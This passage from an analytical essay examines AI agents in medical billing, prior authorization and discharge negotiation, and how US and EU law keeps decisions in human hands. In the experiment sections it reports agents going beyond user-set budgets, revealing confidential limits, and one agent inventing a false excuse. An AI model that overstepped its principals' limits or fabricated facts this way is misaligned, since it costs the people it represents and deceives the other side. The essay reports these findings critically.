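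How the other side negotiates may also matter. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) describes three experiments on when people opt for tactics such as lying, withholding information and feigning anger. The Psychologist reports that people in this research became more willing to endorse deception after facing a tough automated negotiator and less willing after facing a fair one, although neither negotiator had deceived them. If a hospital sets its agent to bargain hard, patients could therefore respond with less truthful agents of their own. The reported changes were in what people endorsed or intended, which may overstate what they would do about their own health care.

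A safer instruction would state the limits as well as the goal, such as "find the lowest price among the places my surgeon has approved, and don't misstate my symptoms, my history, my help at home or any other offer". The mandate for Frank's agent already forbids lying about his condition to get a better deal. The experiments suggest listing the specific lies the agent must not tell, and having Frank confirm its factual claims before it sends them. Köbis and colleagues also recommend that people always have the option not to delegate. After trying both, 74 per cent of their participants said they would rather do the task themselves than delegate it.

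### Harder cases, obsolete skills and practice days

Delegation might help preserve skill by freeing people for work that needs them more. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) suggests that AI could take over repetitive tasks such as documentation, billing and scheduling. A nurse who no longer phones twenty care homes could spend the hour with a confused patient whose children disagree about where he should live, which would also give her more practice at moral judgement. But her manager could use the hour to give her more patients instead. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (Mittelstadt, 2021) considers both the possibility that AI will increase face-to-face time and the possibility that it will reduce it. Beginners also learn from easy cases, and *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that relying too much on AI may harm early-career doctors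 most.

A bolder reply is that some skills are worth losing. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the result "skill reallocation" and compare it with the effects of calculators and autopilot. Doctors who put less effort into spotting growths can put more into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. On this view, losing some skills is safe if the hospital keeps the ones people need when the software is missing, faulty or misleading.

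Suppose the software raised detection in the Polish centres by 8.1 points, from 28.4 to 36.5 per cent, while detection without it fell to 22.4 per cent. Doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the software was off in fewer than about 57 per cent of examinations. But if detection with the software is only 25.3 per cent, as the Polish centres recorded, patients are worse off however rarely it is off. The reply therefore needs evidence that doctors using the software do better than they did before they had it, not just better than they now do without it.

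The reply is also weaker for anyone whose job is to check the software. Nobody needs to preserve the skill of comparing twenty price lists by hand, but a reviewer needs to know when a patient is too ill to move in order to catch the software's mistakes, so more software can't make up for losing that knowledge. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) makes this point about ultrasound, but notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that field.

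Hospitals could try to preserve such skills through practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the software off, and separate records of how well staff do with and without it. However, the Polish doctors were already working without the software in 648 of 1,382 examinations (47 per cent), and detection fell in those examinations. If the fall was real deskilling, alternating alone didn't prevent it. Practice may need feedback, such as telling doctors afterwards what they missed.

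Software can also help people learn skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds in a laboratory model while a program showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. In the final test, with the guidance off, they did better than an unguided group on six measures. But they had made every stitch themselves, which is very different from approving a robot's stitches.

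### A trial that could decide

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without the software in random order. These would rule out many of the other explanations, but if lost skill takes months to return, doctors who start with the software will carry the loss into the period without it. Comparing separate groups of doctors, one with the software and one without, over the same months avoids this problem.

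A health authority could randomly assign hospitals to three groups for a year of discharge planning. One would keep planning by hand, another would use an agent, and the third would use the agent but plan by hand for one week a month, with feedback. Every three months, all the staff would judge the same written cases without help. Some cases would contain a problem that nobody mentions, such as a diabetic patient going to a centre that doesn't monitor glucose. Staff would first write down anything that concerned them, then get the prompt "Is there anything here that the patient should decide?" Staff who needed the prompt to find the problem had failed to notice it, while those who still couldn't say what was wrong may have lost the skill or never had it. To test the agents' conduct, the authority could also randomly vary whether staff gave them a list of rules or only a goal, and check what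 the agents told insurers against the patients' records.

If unaided judgement held up equally well in all three groups, the worry about skill would look exaggerated, at least over a year. If it fell only in the hospitals that never planned by hand, practice would be worth the time it takes. If it fell with or without practice weeks but patients still did better overall, including on days when the agent was down or wrong, hospitals might be able to do without the skill. Timesheets would show whether the freed hours went to the harder cases. A year is too short to show what happens to nurses who train entirely with agents, so the authority would need to test the new recruits again after several years.

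## What happens when both sides negotiate through agents?

If Frank has an agent while the insurer and the hospital still rely on people, the agent mostly corrects an imbalance. It files the appeal he would never have got round to, and a clerk has to answer it. But the insurer can respond by buying its own agent. The two agents may then exchange repeated refusals and appeals, each acting for its own side, while Frank waits as long as before.

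### A race that neither side would choose

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to automate its refusals, and a hospital is deciding whether to automate its appeals. The table gives invented results in millions of dollars a year, compared with neither side automating. The software costs each buyer $1 million. If only one side buys it, that side wins $3 million from the other. If both buy it, the winnings cancel out.

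| | Hospital doesn't automate appeals | Hospital automates appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer doesn't automate refusals | Insurer 0, hospital 0 | Insurer −3, hospital +2 |
| Insurer automates refusals | Insurer +2, hospital −3 | Insurer −1, hospital −1 |

The insurer does better by automating, whatever the hospital does. It gains $2 million instead of nothing if the hospital doesn't automate, and loses $1 million instead of $3 million if the hospital does. The hospital faces the same choice, so both automate, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither side is greedy or careless.

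If the software also saved each buyer $1.5 million in wages, both would still automate, but each would end up $0.5 million ahead. So the result depends a good deal on whether automation makes the whole process cheaper or only helps each side against the other.

The evidence so far is discouraging, though thin. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (Peterson Health Technology Institute, 2026) reports on a January 2026 workshop of leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. According to *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026), the report found that AI may cut a single organisation's spending on prior authorization but hasn't cut costs across the system. One hospital-side participant complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions", so the review queue kept growing. These are workshop participants' impressions,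 and nobody has yet properly measured the system-wide cost.

An insurer and a hospital also deal with each other year after year, so each could show restraint for as long as the other does. This is easier with one partner than with many, and Bradford Bichey, a nose and sinus specialist in Indiana, told Collins that his practice sees hundreds of types of insurance.

### How far the race has gone

In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 large American health insurers. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, report that 84 per cent were using AI for some purpose, possibly only marketing. Fewer used it for claims (44 per cent) or prior authorization (37 per cent, or about 34 insurers), and some of those 34 may have used it only to approve requests faster. The figures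 are probably higher now.

*AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) describes hospitals using software that listens to consultations and chooses billing codes, while insurers use software to audit claims and issue refusals. Bichey built his own tool after insurers went from sending him about five demands for documents at a time to sending 50. When someone says "United" during a visit, the program prepares a request that fits UnitedHealthcare's published rules. If the insurer refuses anyway, he sends the same document back and points to the paragraph it overlooked. He says he hasn't needed a phone call with an insurer's doctor in two years.

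*Northwell puts AI agents to work*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the New York hospital group Northwell uses agents for back-office work and is exploring one that would interpret insurers' more subjective rules. *How Northwestern Medicine's CFO is using AI agents in payer negotiations*, published there in December 2026, describes how the Chicago hospital group's finance chief uses agents to prepare for price negotiations with insurers and seek targeted increases. A contract covers thousands of patients, so a small advantage in negotiating it can be worth more than winning many appeals. An executive at UNC Health in North Carolina told Gale that hospitals can use such data to "make payers come to the table" and can also challenge insurers' excessive requests for information. A contract that limited those requests would ease some of the conflict between the two sides.

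The insurer UnitedHealth forecasts that AI will save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA forecasts savings of about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Part of what each company counts as a saving could be a cost to the other.

### The Stanford group's analysis

Mello and colleagues at Stanford University study what they call an "arms race" in utilization review, the process in which insurers decide whether to pay for care that a doctor recommends. They see benefits in software that approves clearly acceptable requests, helps doctors complete the forms and drafts appeals, but they mainly fear that cheaper reviews will expand a flawed process.

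If an insurer refuses 5 per cent of requests for a $400 treatment, reviewing them saves it an average of $20 per request, before the cost of the review. That justifies a $2 review but not a $40 one. Cheaper reviews could therefore mean that every patient who needs the treatment has to ask permission, even if the treatment itself hasn't changed.

The group also describes how software can make old mistakes permanent. Some tools use an insurer's past decisions to predict which appeals will succeed. If an insurer has wrongly rejected nearly every appeal over a certain scan, the hospital's tool will recommend against appealing. The insurer then faces fewer challenges, and its own software, trained on its past decisions, treats the refusals as correct. Together, the two programs keep the wrong decisions in place, although nobody at either organisation chose this.

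Mello and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Insurers and hospitals should vet tools before using them and monitor them afterwards, with the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly mark a request as unacceptable.
- They should check for bias and outdated rules, and not only for speed or approval rates.
- They should train the staff who use the tools.
- Insurers should have to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. A medical professional should assess complex requests without an AI summary or a recommendation to refuse.
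- Insurers should tell the public and regulators which tools they use, how they use them and what results they get.

The fourth recommendation would make the most difference. A reviewer who starts from the patient's file can't repeat a mistake from a summary, and doctors in the experiments on automation bias did worse after seeing flawed advice. The recommendation would also cost more, and the group accepts that insurers would save less time.

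But it restrains only insurers. In the table, an insurer that stops automating refusals while the hospital keeps automating appeals loses $3 million. Whether that is unfair depends on which refusals the hospital overturns. If they were wrongful, the insurer is only paying what it owed. If the hospital is wearing down reviewers with weak appeals, the plan's other members will pay for those appeals. The payoff table doesn't separate these cases because it counts every dollar alike.

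### Whether billing software adds billions

Insurers say that hospitals are already winning the dispute over AI billing, while hospitals say they are losing it (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). The dispute is about coding, which turns the record of a patient's care into categories that determine the payment. A second diagnosis, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, can move the same hospital stay into a better-paid category. Sometimes a single laboratory value is enough to support the second diagnosis, and software can check every value in the record.

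In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated that a sharp rise in complex diagnoses had added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70 per cent of this came from secondary diagnoses, and the association found no matching change in treatment. The claim of "billions" is based on an earlier national estimate of $2.3 billion over three years, which HFMA (2026), an association of health finance managers, reported in March. Outpatient care accounted for more than two thirds of that estimate.

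Companies that make the tools reply that hospitals had for years failed to document patients' conditions fully and that the software corrects this. They blame the billing system, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. The association also accuses insurers of using these claims as a pretext for paying less. All three groups have money at stake, since insurers pay less if people distrust the codes, hospitals earn more if the codes stand, and the companies want to keep selling the software.

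The most concrete evidence comes from maternity care. Becker's Payer Issues' *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions* reports that diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss rose from about 4 per cent of maternity patients in mid-2022 to more than 12 per cent by early 2025. Dangerous blood loss itself is unlikely to have tripled. But those figures come from the tenth of hospitals where recorded complexity grew fastest, so they exaggerate what happened elsewhere. The role of AI was also inferred from patterns in the claims, which hospitals could have produced by hiring better clerks.

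Both sides may be right. Perhaps 12 per cent of the women had mild anaemia all along, and hospitals used to leave it off the bill because it needed little treatment. The new codes would then be accurate, but insurers would be paying more for the same care. Independent clinicians could check this by reading a sample of records from 2022 and 2025 without knowing the year or the code. If they found the anaemia equally often in both years, the hospitals had been under-recording it. Someone would then have to decide whether the price for the category, set when hospitals recorded less, was still right.

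### Whether a stronger agent gets a better deal

No published experiment has tested a hospital's agent negotiating with an insurer's over real claims. The closest tests concern ordinary buying and selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had the list price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent had the list price and the estimated wholesale cost.

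Against a strong counterpart, a weaker model paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong model when buying and took in 7 to 14 per cent less when selling. These percentages come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so they mostly describe property deals. In general, the seller's choice of model affected the price more than the buyer's. If the same holds for hospital care, Frank might gain little from paying for a better agent, while the hospital could gain a lot.

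In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents trade real people's belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. In the one version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the three parallel versions, participants had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

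For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are 12 or 13 per cent of the mean price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the price, so someone with a weak agent probably couldn't make up for it with tougher instructions.

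Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, with an even deal in the middle and a bad deal for one side at each end, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But if one end of the scale stood for the seller and the other for the buyer, Haiku's bad sales and bad purchases would have cancelled out in the average. The rankings avoid this problem. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. These participants could compare both sets of results, whereas a patient sees only one.

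Anthropic calls this a pilot with a self-selected group. Its employees were trading ping-pong balls with colleagues, and no company was trying to exploit them. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth buying, though it published the unflattering results too.

### Mistakes that keep recurring

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some agents broke the limits their users had set. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did worst, going over budget in about 12 per cent of cases and selling below cost in about 8 per cent. The better models mostly stayed below 3 per cent. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget when asked, then accepted a price above the list price. Others kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

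Agents also negotiated smaller discounts when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, although the agents were told to get the lowest price every time. This creates a problem for the delegation token, the signed document that shows a hospital what Frank's agent may do. If the token says that the agent may spend up to $5,000 on a bed, the aged-care centre learns what Frank would pay, and his own agent may stop negotiating once the price falls below that. It would be safer for Frank's bank to enforce the limit without showing it to either agent.

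*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, found a different weakness, which was that agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. The study simulated markets in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents, mostly selling Mexican food or building work. A purchase counted as a success only if it met all of the customer's requirements. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result.

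In 60 to 100 per cent of cases, agents took the first proposal they received, and they hardly ever took the third. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but it rewards whoever answers fastest. The hospital's first offer to Frank was the $16,300 plan. An agent that took the first proposal would have accepted it before the aged-care centre replied.

Longer lists of options reduced customers' total benefit. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, it fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. So an agent that can search every hospital in the state may choose worse than one given a short list by Frank's surgeon.

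Developers have replaced all these models, and newer ones probably break fewer limits. But the gap between strong and weak agents may not close, because if every agent improves equally, the stronger one keeps its advantage.

### Fairness to patients with weaker agents

It is uncertain how much money a weak agent would cost a patient. On Frank's $9,000 plan, a loss of 2 per cent would be $180 and a loss of 12 per cent about $1,080. Neither experiment involved medical prices, so these figures only give a sense of scale. The patient will probably have the weaker agent, because a hospital group can spread the cost of the best model over thousands of negotiations, while Frank may be using a free agent that came with his phone, and some patients will have no agent at all.

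If a rehabilitation centre's agent gives its last bed to the patient whose agent argues best, the bed may go to someone who needs it less, which is worse than losing money. A centre can prevent this by having a nurse decide who comes first or by using a fixed assessment. With a fixed price, everyone would also pay the same however good their agent is, although good agents could no longer win discounts. Fixed prices still seem better for care that people can't postpone.

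Patients who get a worse deal may not notice, so complaints won't reveal the problem. A regulator could compare what patients with different agents, or with none, paid for the same service at the same hospital.

### What agents owe the other side

Negotiators don't have to reveal everything. Frank's agent may withhold the most he could pay, and the centre may withhold the least it would accept. But neither side should make a false statement of fact, even if the other has software to check it.

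Documents written for an insurer's software fall in between. Bichey's program may write that a routine examination "was insufficient" to see deep into the nose, because the insurer pays for an endoscopy only in that case. The sentence helps a deserving patient if he tried the routine examination and couldn't see enough, but it is a false statement in his name if the program added it only because the rule requires it. A doctor should therefore confirm each factual claim that the program adds to match an insurer's rule.

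Agents can also make things up without being told to deceive. In Project Deal, one agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for a late reply and blamed a made-up house move. That was harmless, but the same behaviour could lead an agent to invent a flight of stairs in Frank's case.

Insurers also have a duty to be honest. A doctor told Collins that an insurer had refused to approve surgery for an eight-year-old with well-documented, recurrent ear infections. The doctor believes the insurer's software read only the part of her note where she called that day's infection "acute". She may be wrong about the cause, but she can't easily correct a mistake if the insurer doesn't disclose how it read the file. According to Mello and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

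Once enough hospitals' agents exaggerate, an insurer has reason to demand more proof from everyone. Patients whose doctors are honest then wait longer too.

### Who pays for the race

Much of the harm falls on people who take no part in the negotiation. In a survey described by AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, actuaries at 27 American health plans ranked AI-assisted billing as the leading reason for costs to rise in 2027. The actuaries work for one side of the dispute, but if they are right, employers and workers will pay higher premiums. When a contract negotiation fails, patients can lose their doctors. Medical Economics' *Health system leaders on AI, affordability and the payer squeeze* (2026) notes that such disputes can interrupt cancer treatment even if the two sides later agree.

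Refusals can also damage trust. A patient of Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, had reluctantly agreed to have a tumour removed from her sinus. Her insurer refused to pay because she hadn't tried an antibiotic first, and she phoned to ask whether she should try one. Scott thought the idea preposterous, but he had to persuade her again to have the operation. Even if the insurer agreed on appeal to pay for it, that wouldn't undo her doubts.

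Insurers and hospitals can avoid some of this by automating together. In October 2026 Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts and the hospital group Tufts Medicine announced that they would jointly automate prior authorization (Pennic, 2026, *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and NEHEN*). If both sides work from the same rules and records, they have less to dispute, and a request that meets the rules can go through at once. The two are also launching a health plan together, which gives them another reason to cooperate. But a patient isn't a party to their agreement. If the shared rules wrongly exclude her treatment, the hospital's software may never send the request, and she would have no refusal to appeal. Her doctor would need to be able to see the rule and challenge it on her behalf.

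## What the law keeps in human hands

If two companies' programs settle a patient's claim, whether she has a legal right to have a person decide it depends on where she lives, who pays for her care and what the software decided. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some policies require a person to make every decision of a certain kind. In Canada, for example, a person must make the final decision whenever a federal agency's ruling is likely to have a high impact. Other laws require a person only for refusals, and some only promise a human review to people who ask for one.

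The reviewer's workload depends on which decisions the law requires a person to make. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests and refuses 80, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each case. Deciding every request would take her about 83 hours, and deciding only the refusals would take less than seven. If she reviewed refusals only when patients asked, and 12 per cent of those refused did so, as in Medicare Advantage, the work would take less than an hour. A rule that covers only refusals can still protect patients well, because an insurer willing to pay for 83 hours of review could spend a full hour on each refusal. But none of the main American and European rules sets a minimum review time.

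### California reserves refusals for clinicians

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120) took effect in January 2025. Insurers had refused about a quarter of claims in the state the year before, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

California already had a rule that "no individual" except a licensed clinician could refuse care as medically unnecessary, but an insurer could have argued that software isn't an individual. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software now may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician competent in the relevant field must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

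Insurers may still use software to prepare the decision, but the software must draw on the patient's own records and circumstances where they apply. It can't rely solely on data about a group, which rules out a forecast based only on what happened to other patients. Regulators may inspect the software, and the insurer must review its results periodically.

Other parts of the same section make a refusal easier to challenge. The insurer must decide within five business days of getting the information it needs, or 72 hours in urgent cases. It must explain its clinical reasons and give the patient's doctor the name and direct phone number of the clinician responsible. If treatment is already under way, the insurer can't stop it until the doctor has heard about the decision and agreed to a plan for further care.

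The act does less than the California State Senate promised in a statement that "the human element will always determine quality medical treatments". One sentence of the act, taken literally, would reserve every finding of medical necessity for a clinician, but the ban on software covers only refusals, delays and changes. An insurer can also let software refuse a claim because the plan excludes the service, since that isn't a question of medical necessity.

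A doctor who signed refusals without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly could, would break this law. The regulator can inspect the software and impose penalties, but it might not detect the violation, because the law doesn't require insurers to record how long their doctors spend on a case.

### Who falls outside the American rules

Several other states have passed similar laws. KFF describes an Illinois law under which only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the refusal can't be based solely on an automated process. Alabama requires software to take account of the patient's clinical history. Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit automated systems at any time. Disclosure and audits help people find bad decisions, but they don't put a person in charge of individual decisions.

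Since 2023, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must also review any refusal based on medical necessity, but a reviewer whose employer expects her to match a program's forecast could meet this requirement and still ignore the patient's circumstances. In 2024 the government proposed further rules on bias in these plans' AI, but the Trump administration didn't adopt them.

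The rules for private Medicaid plans don't mention AI, but they require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to refuse care. This avoids the problem with California's old rule, which restricted which people could refuse care without requiring a person to make the decision.

The largest gap is in health plans where employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, often hiring an insurance company only to handle the claims. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, exempts these self-funded plans from most state insurance laws when a private employer runs them. Most Americans with insurance through work are in self-funded plans. Two colleagues in California could therefore have cards from the same insurance company, but only one would have a right to a clinician's decision.

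Workers in self-funded plans have some protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, although the government hasn't explained what that means when software does the reviewing. The Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator for refusing claims without assessing them individually, and the case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the patients. Workers can also appeal to an independent reviewer outside the plan. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals that involve clinical questions, but the pledge is voluntary.

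The federal government may also weaken the state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states their general powers to protect consumers. As of May 2026, this was still a recommendation.

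Much would depend on whether Congress or the courts treated a law like California's as regulating AI or as regulating insurance. If they struck out only the part about software, the older rule about individuals would remain, and insurers could again argue that it doesn't apply to software.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies outside medicine. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and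 demand that a human intervene.

Decisions based on health data, which include most of what a medical agent would decide, must meet a stricter test. They need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract alone isn't enough.

Green points out that laws covering "solely" automated decisions, read literally, would not apply if a human had even nominal involvement. This gives companies a reason to have someone approve decisions without reviewing them. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The British data-protection authority, which applies a similar rule, has advised that a decision still counts as automated if a person merely "rubberstamped" it.

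In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision that counted, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which companies have to obey even if nobody invokes it.

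The same reasoning could apply to forecasts of how long a patient needs care. If a European insurer required its staff to follow a program's projection, as naviHealth reportedly did, the projection would probably count as the decision. It's harder to say whether it would still count if staff followed it in 80 per cent of cases, because the court set no threshold.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. Companies could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

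Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have partly resisted the Commission's changes. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that seemed to drop the new structure. The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May (2026) again words the provision as a right, but appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts. It also keeps the stricter test for health data, so patients would lose less protection than borrowers.

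The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament probably won't settle its own until February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), and the two then have to agree on a text. Until they do, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Oversight built into the machine

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, takes another approach. Article 14 doesn't reserve particular decisions for people, except that two people usually have to confirm a match when software identifies someone remotely by face or other biometric data. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge should be able to:

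- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Article 26 adds that an organisation using such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is much more specific than calling for a "human in the loop". But knowing about automation bias doesn't eliminate it, and the Act doesn't require anyone to show that the overseers catch mistakes.

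These duties don't apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in May that Parliament and the Council had agreed on a new timetable for high-risk systems, and the change became law in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

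### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green thinks most laws of this kind rest on an untested assumption. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. The last group comes closest to describing a useful reviewer, who can overrule the software, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information herself.

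He finds little evidence that meeting these conditions helps. People who are allowed to overrule an algorithm often do so when it is right, and explanations can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. They also give more weight to whatever the software emphasises, often without noticing. It is also odd that organisations buy software because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

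Green also objects that promising oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but allowed judges to use it as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries remain.

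Promises of human oversight also shift blame from the software to the people overseeing it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns of human "scapegoating", since oversight can fail for reasons that the human doesn't control.

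Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify it in a written report showing that the use doesn't cross a red line, that the software is trustworthy and that the decision is suitable for software. If people are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency also needs experiments showing that they can, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will do the job. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it.

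Green would still let software make a decision mostly or entirely alone if the decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Booking Frank's chest X-ray meets both conditions. Deciding whether a diabetic patient can leave the ward needs more discretion, so a person would decide, and software would help only if research showed that it improved the decision.

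Waiting for proof also harms people if an agent would make fewer mistakes than a hospital's planners, because the planners' extra mistakes continue during every month of testing. Green's answer is presumably that nobody knows whether the agent would make fewer mistakes until someone tests it.

His proposal also concerns governments, and private insurers don't have to persuade a city council. But California already has part of a similar process for insurers. They have to describe in written policies how they use and oversee AI, file these policies with the regulator for approval and give them to anyone who asks. The regulator could refuse approval until an insurer showed that its doctors catch planted errors, although the act doesn't require that evidence.

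### What the person is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three American law professors, are more hopeful about putting people in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, they don't argue for or against delegating decisions, and admit that they generally can't agree on it. Price expects medical AI to do a great deal of good and thinks doctors often won't improve it, while the other two are more sceptical. All three agree that lawmakers place people in automated systems carelessly.

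Crootof and colleagues call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a person to supply the judgement that software lacks and expect to get the strengths of both, but overlook the problems that the combination creates, such as a bored reviewer who stops reading. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole system, as they do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For an insurer, that could mean rules about what the reviewer's screen shows, how many cases she gets in a shift and what happens to her if she disagrees.

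Before any of that, they think, a law should make clear what the person is for. They list nine roles, of which these matter most in medical negotiation:

- **Correction:** she finds and fixes the software's mistakes.
- **Resilience:** she takes over or shuts the system down when it fails.
- **Justification:** she gives reasons for the decision.
- **Dignity:** she makes sure that the patient isn't treated as a mere number.
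- **Accountability:** she answers for the result.
- **Friction:** she slows the process down.

The roles require different people. Someone who corrects errors needs medical knowledge and the file, while someone who protects a patient's dignity probably has to talk to him. California's act seems intended to serve both purposes. When the state adopted it, the president of the California Medical Association said that AI should never replace a doctor's "expertise and compassion". An insurer's doctor who reads files and never meets a patient can supply the expertise, but the patient is unlikely to notice any compassion.

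Green's test may also be too narrow here. He wants evidence that overseers improve outcomes, which makes sense if their job is to correct decisions. But a person who phones Frank to explain a refusal might give him something he is owed even if she never reverses one. If that is why the law requires a person, it should require the phone call, because her signature alone would improve neither the decisions nor how the patient is treated.

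### Three rules and Frank's transfer

We can compare two versions of Frank's case, assuming the AI Act's duties already applied. In the first, the hospital's agent offers him the $3,000 bed and he accepts, as he did before his infection. In the second, his surgeon asks for a longer stay on the ward, and the insurer's software refuses to pay on the grounds that the stay isn't medically necessary.

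| Rule | Frank accepts the agent's offer | The insurer's software refuses the ward |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Nobody has to be involved | A clinician has to decide |
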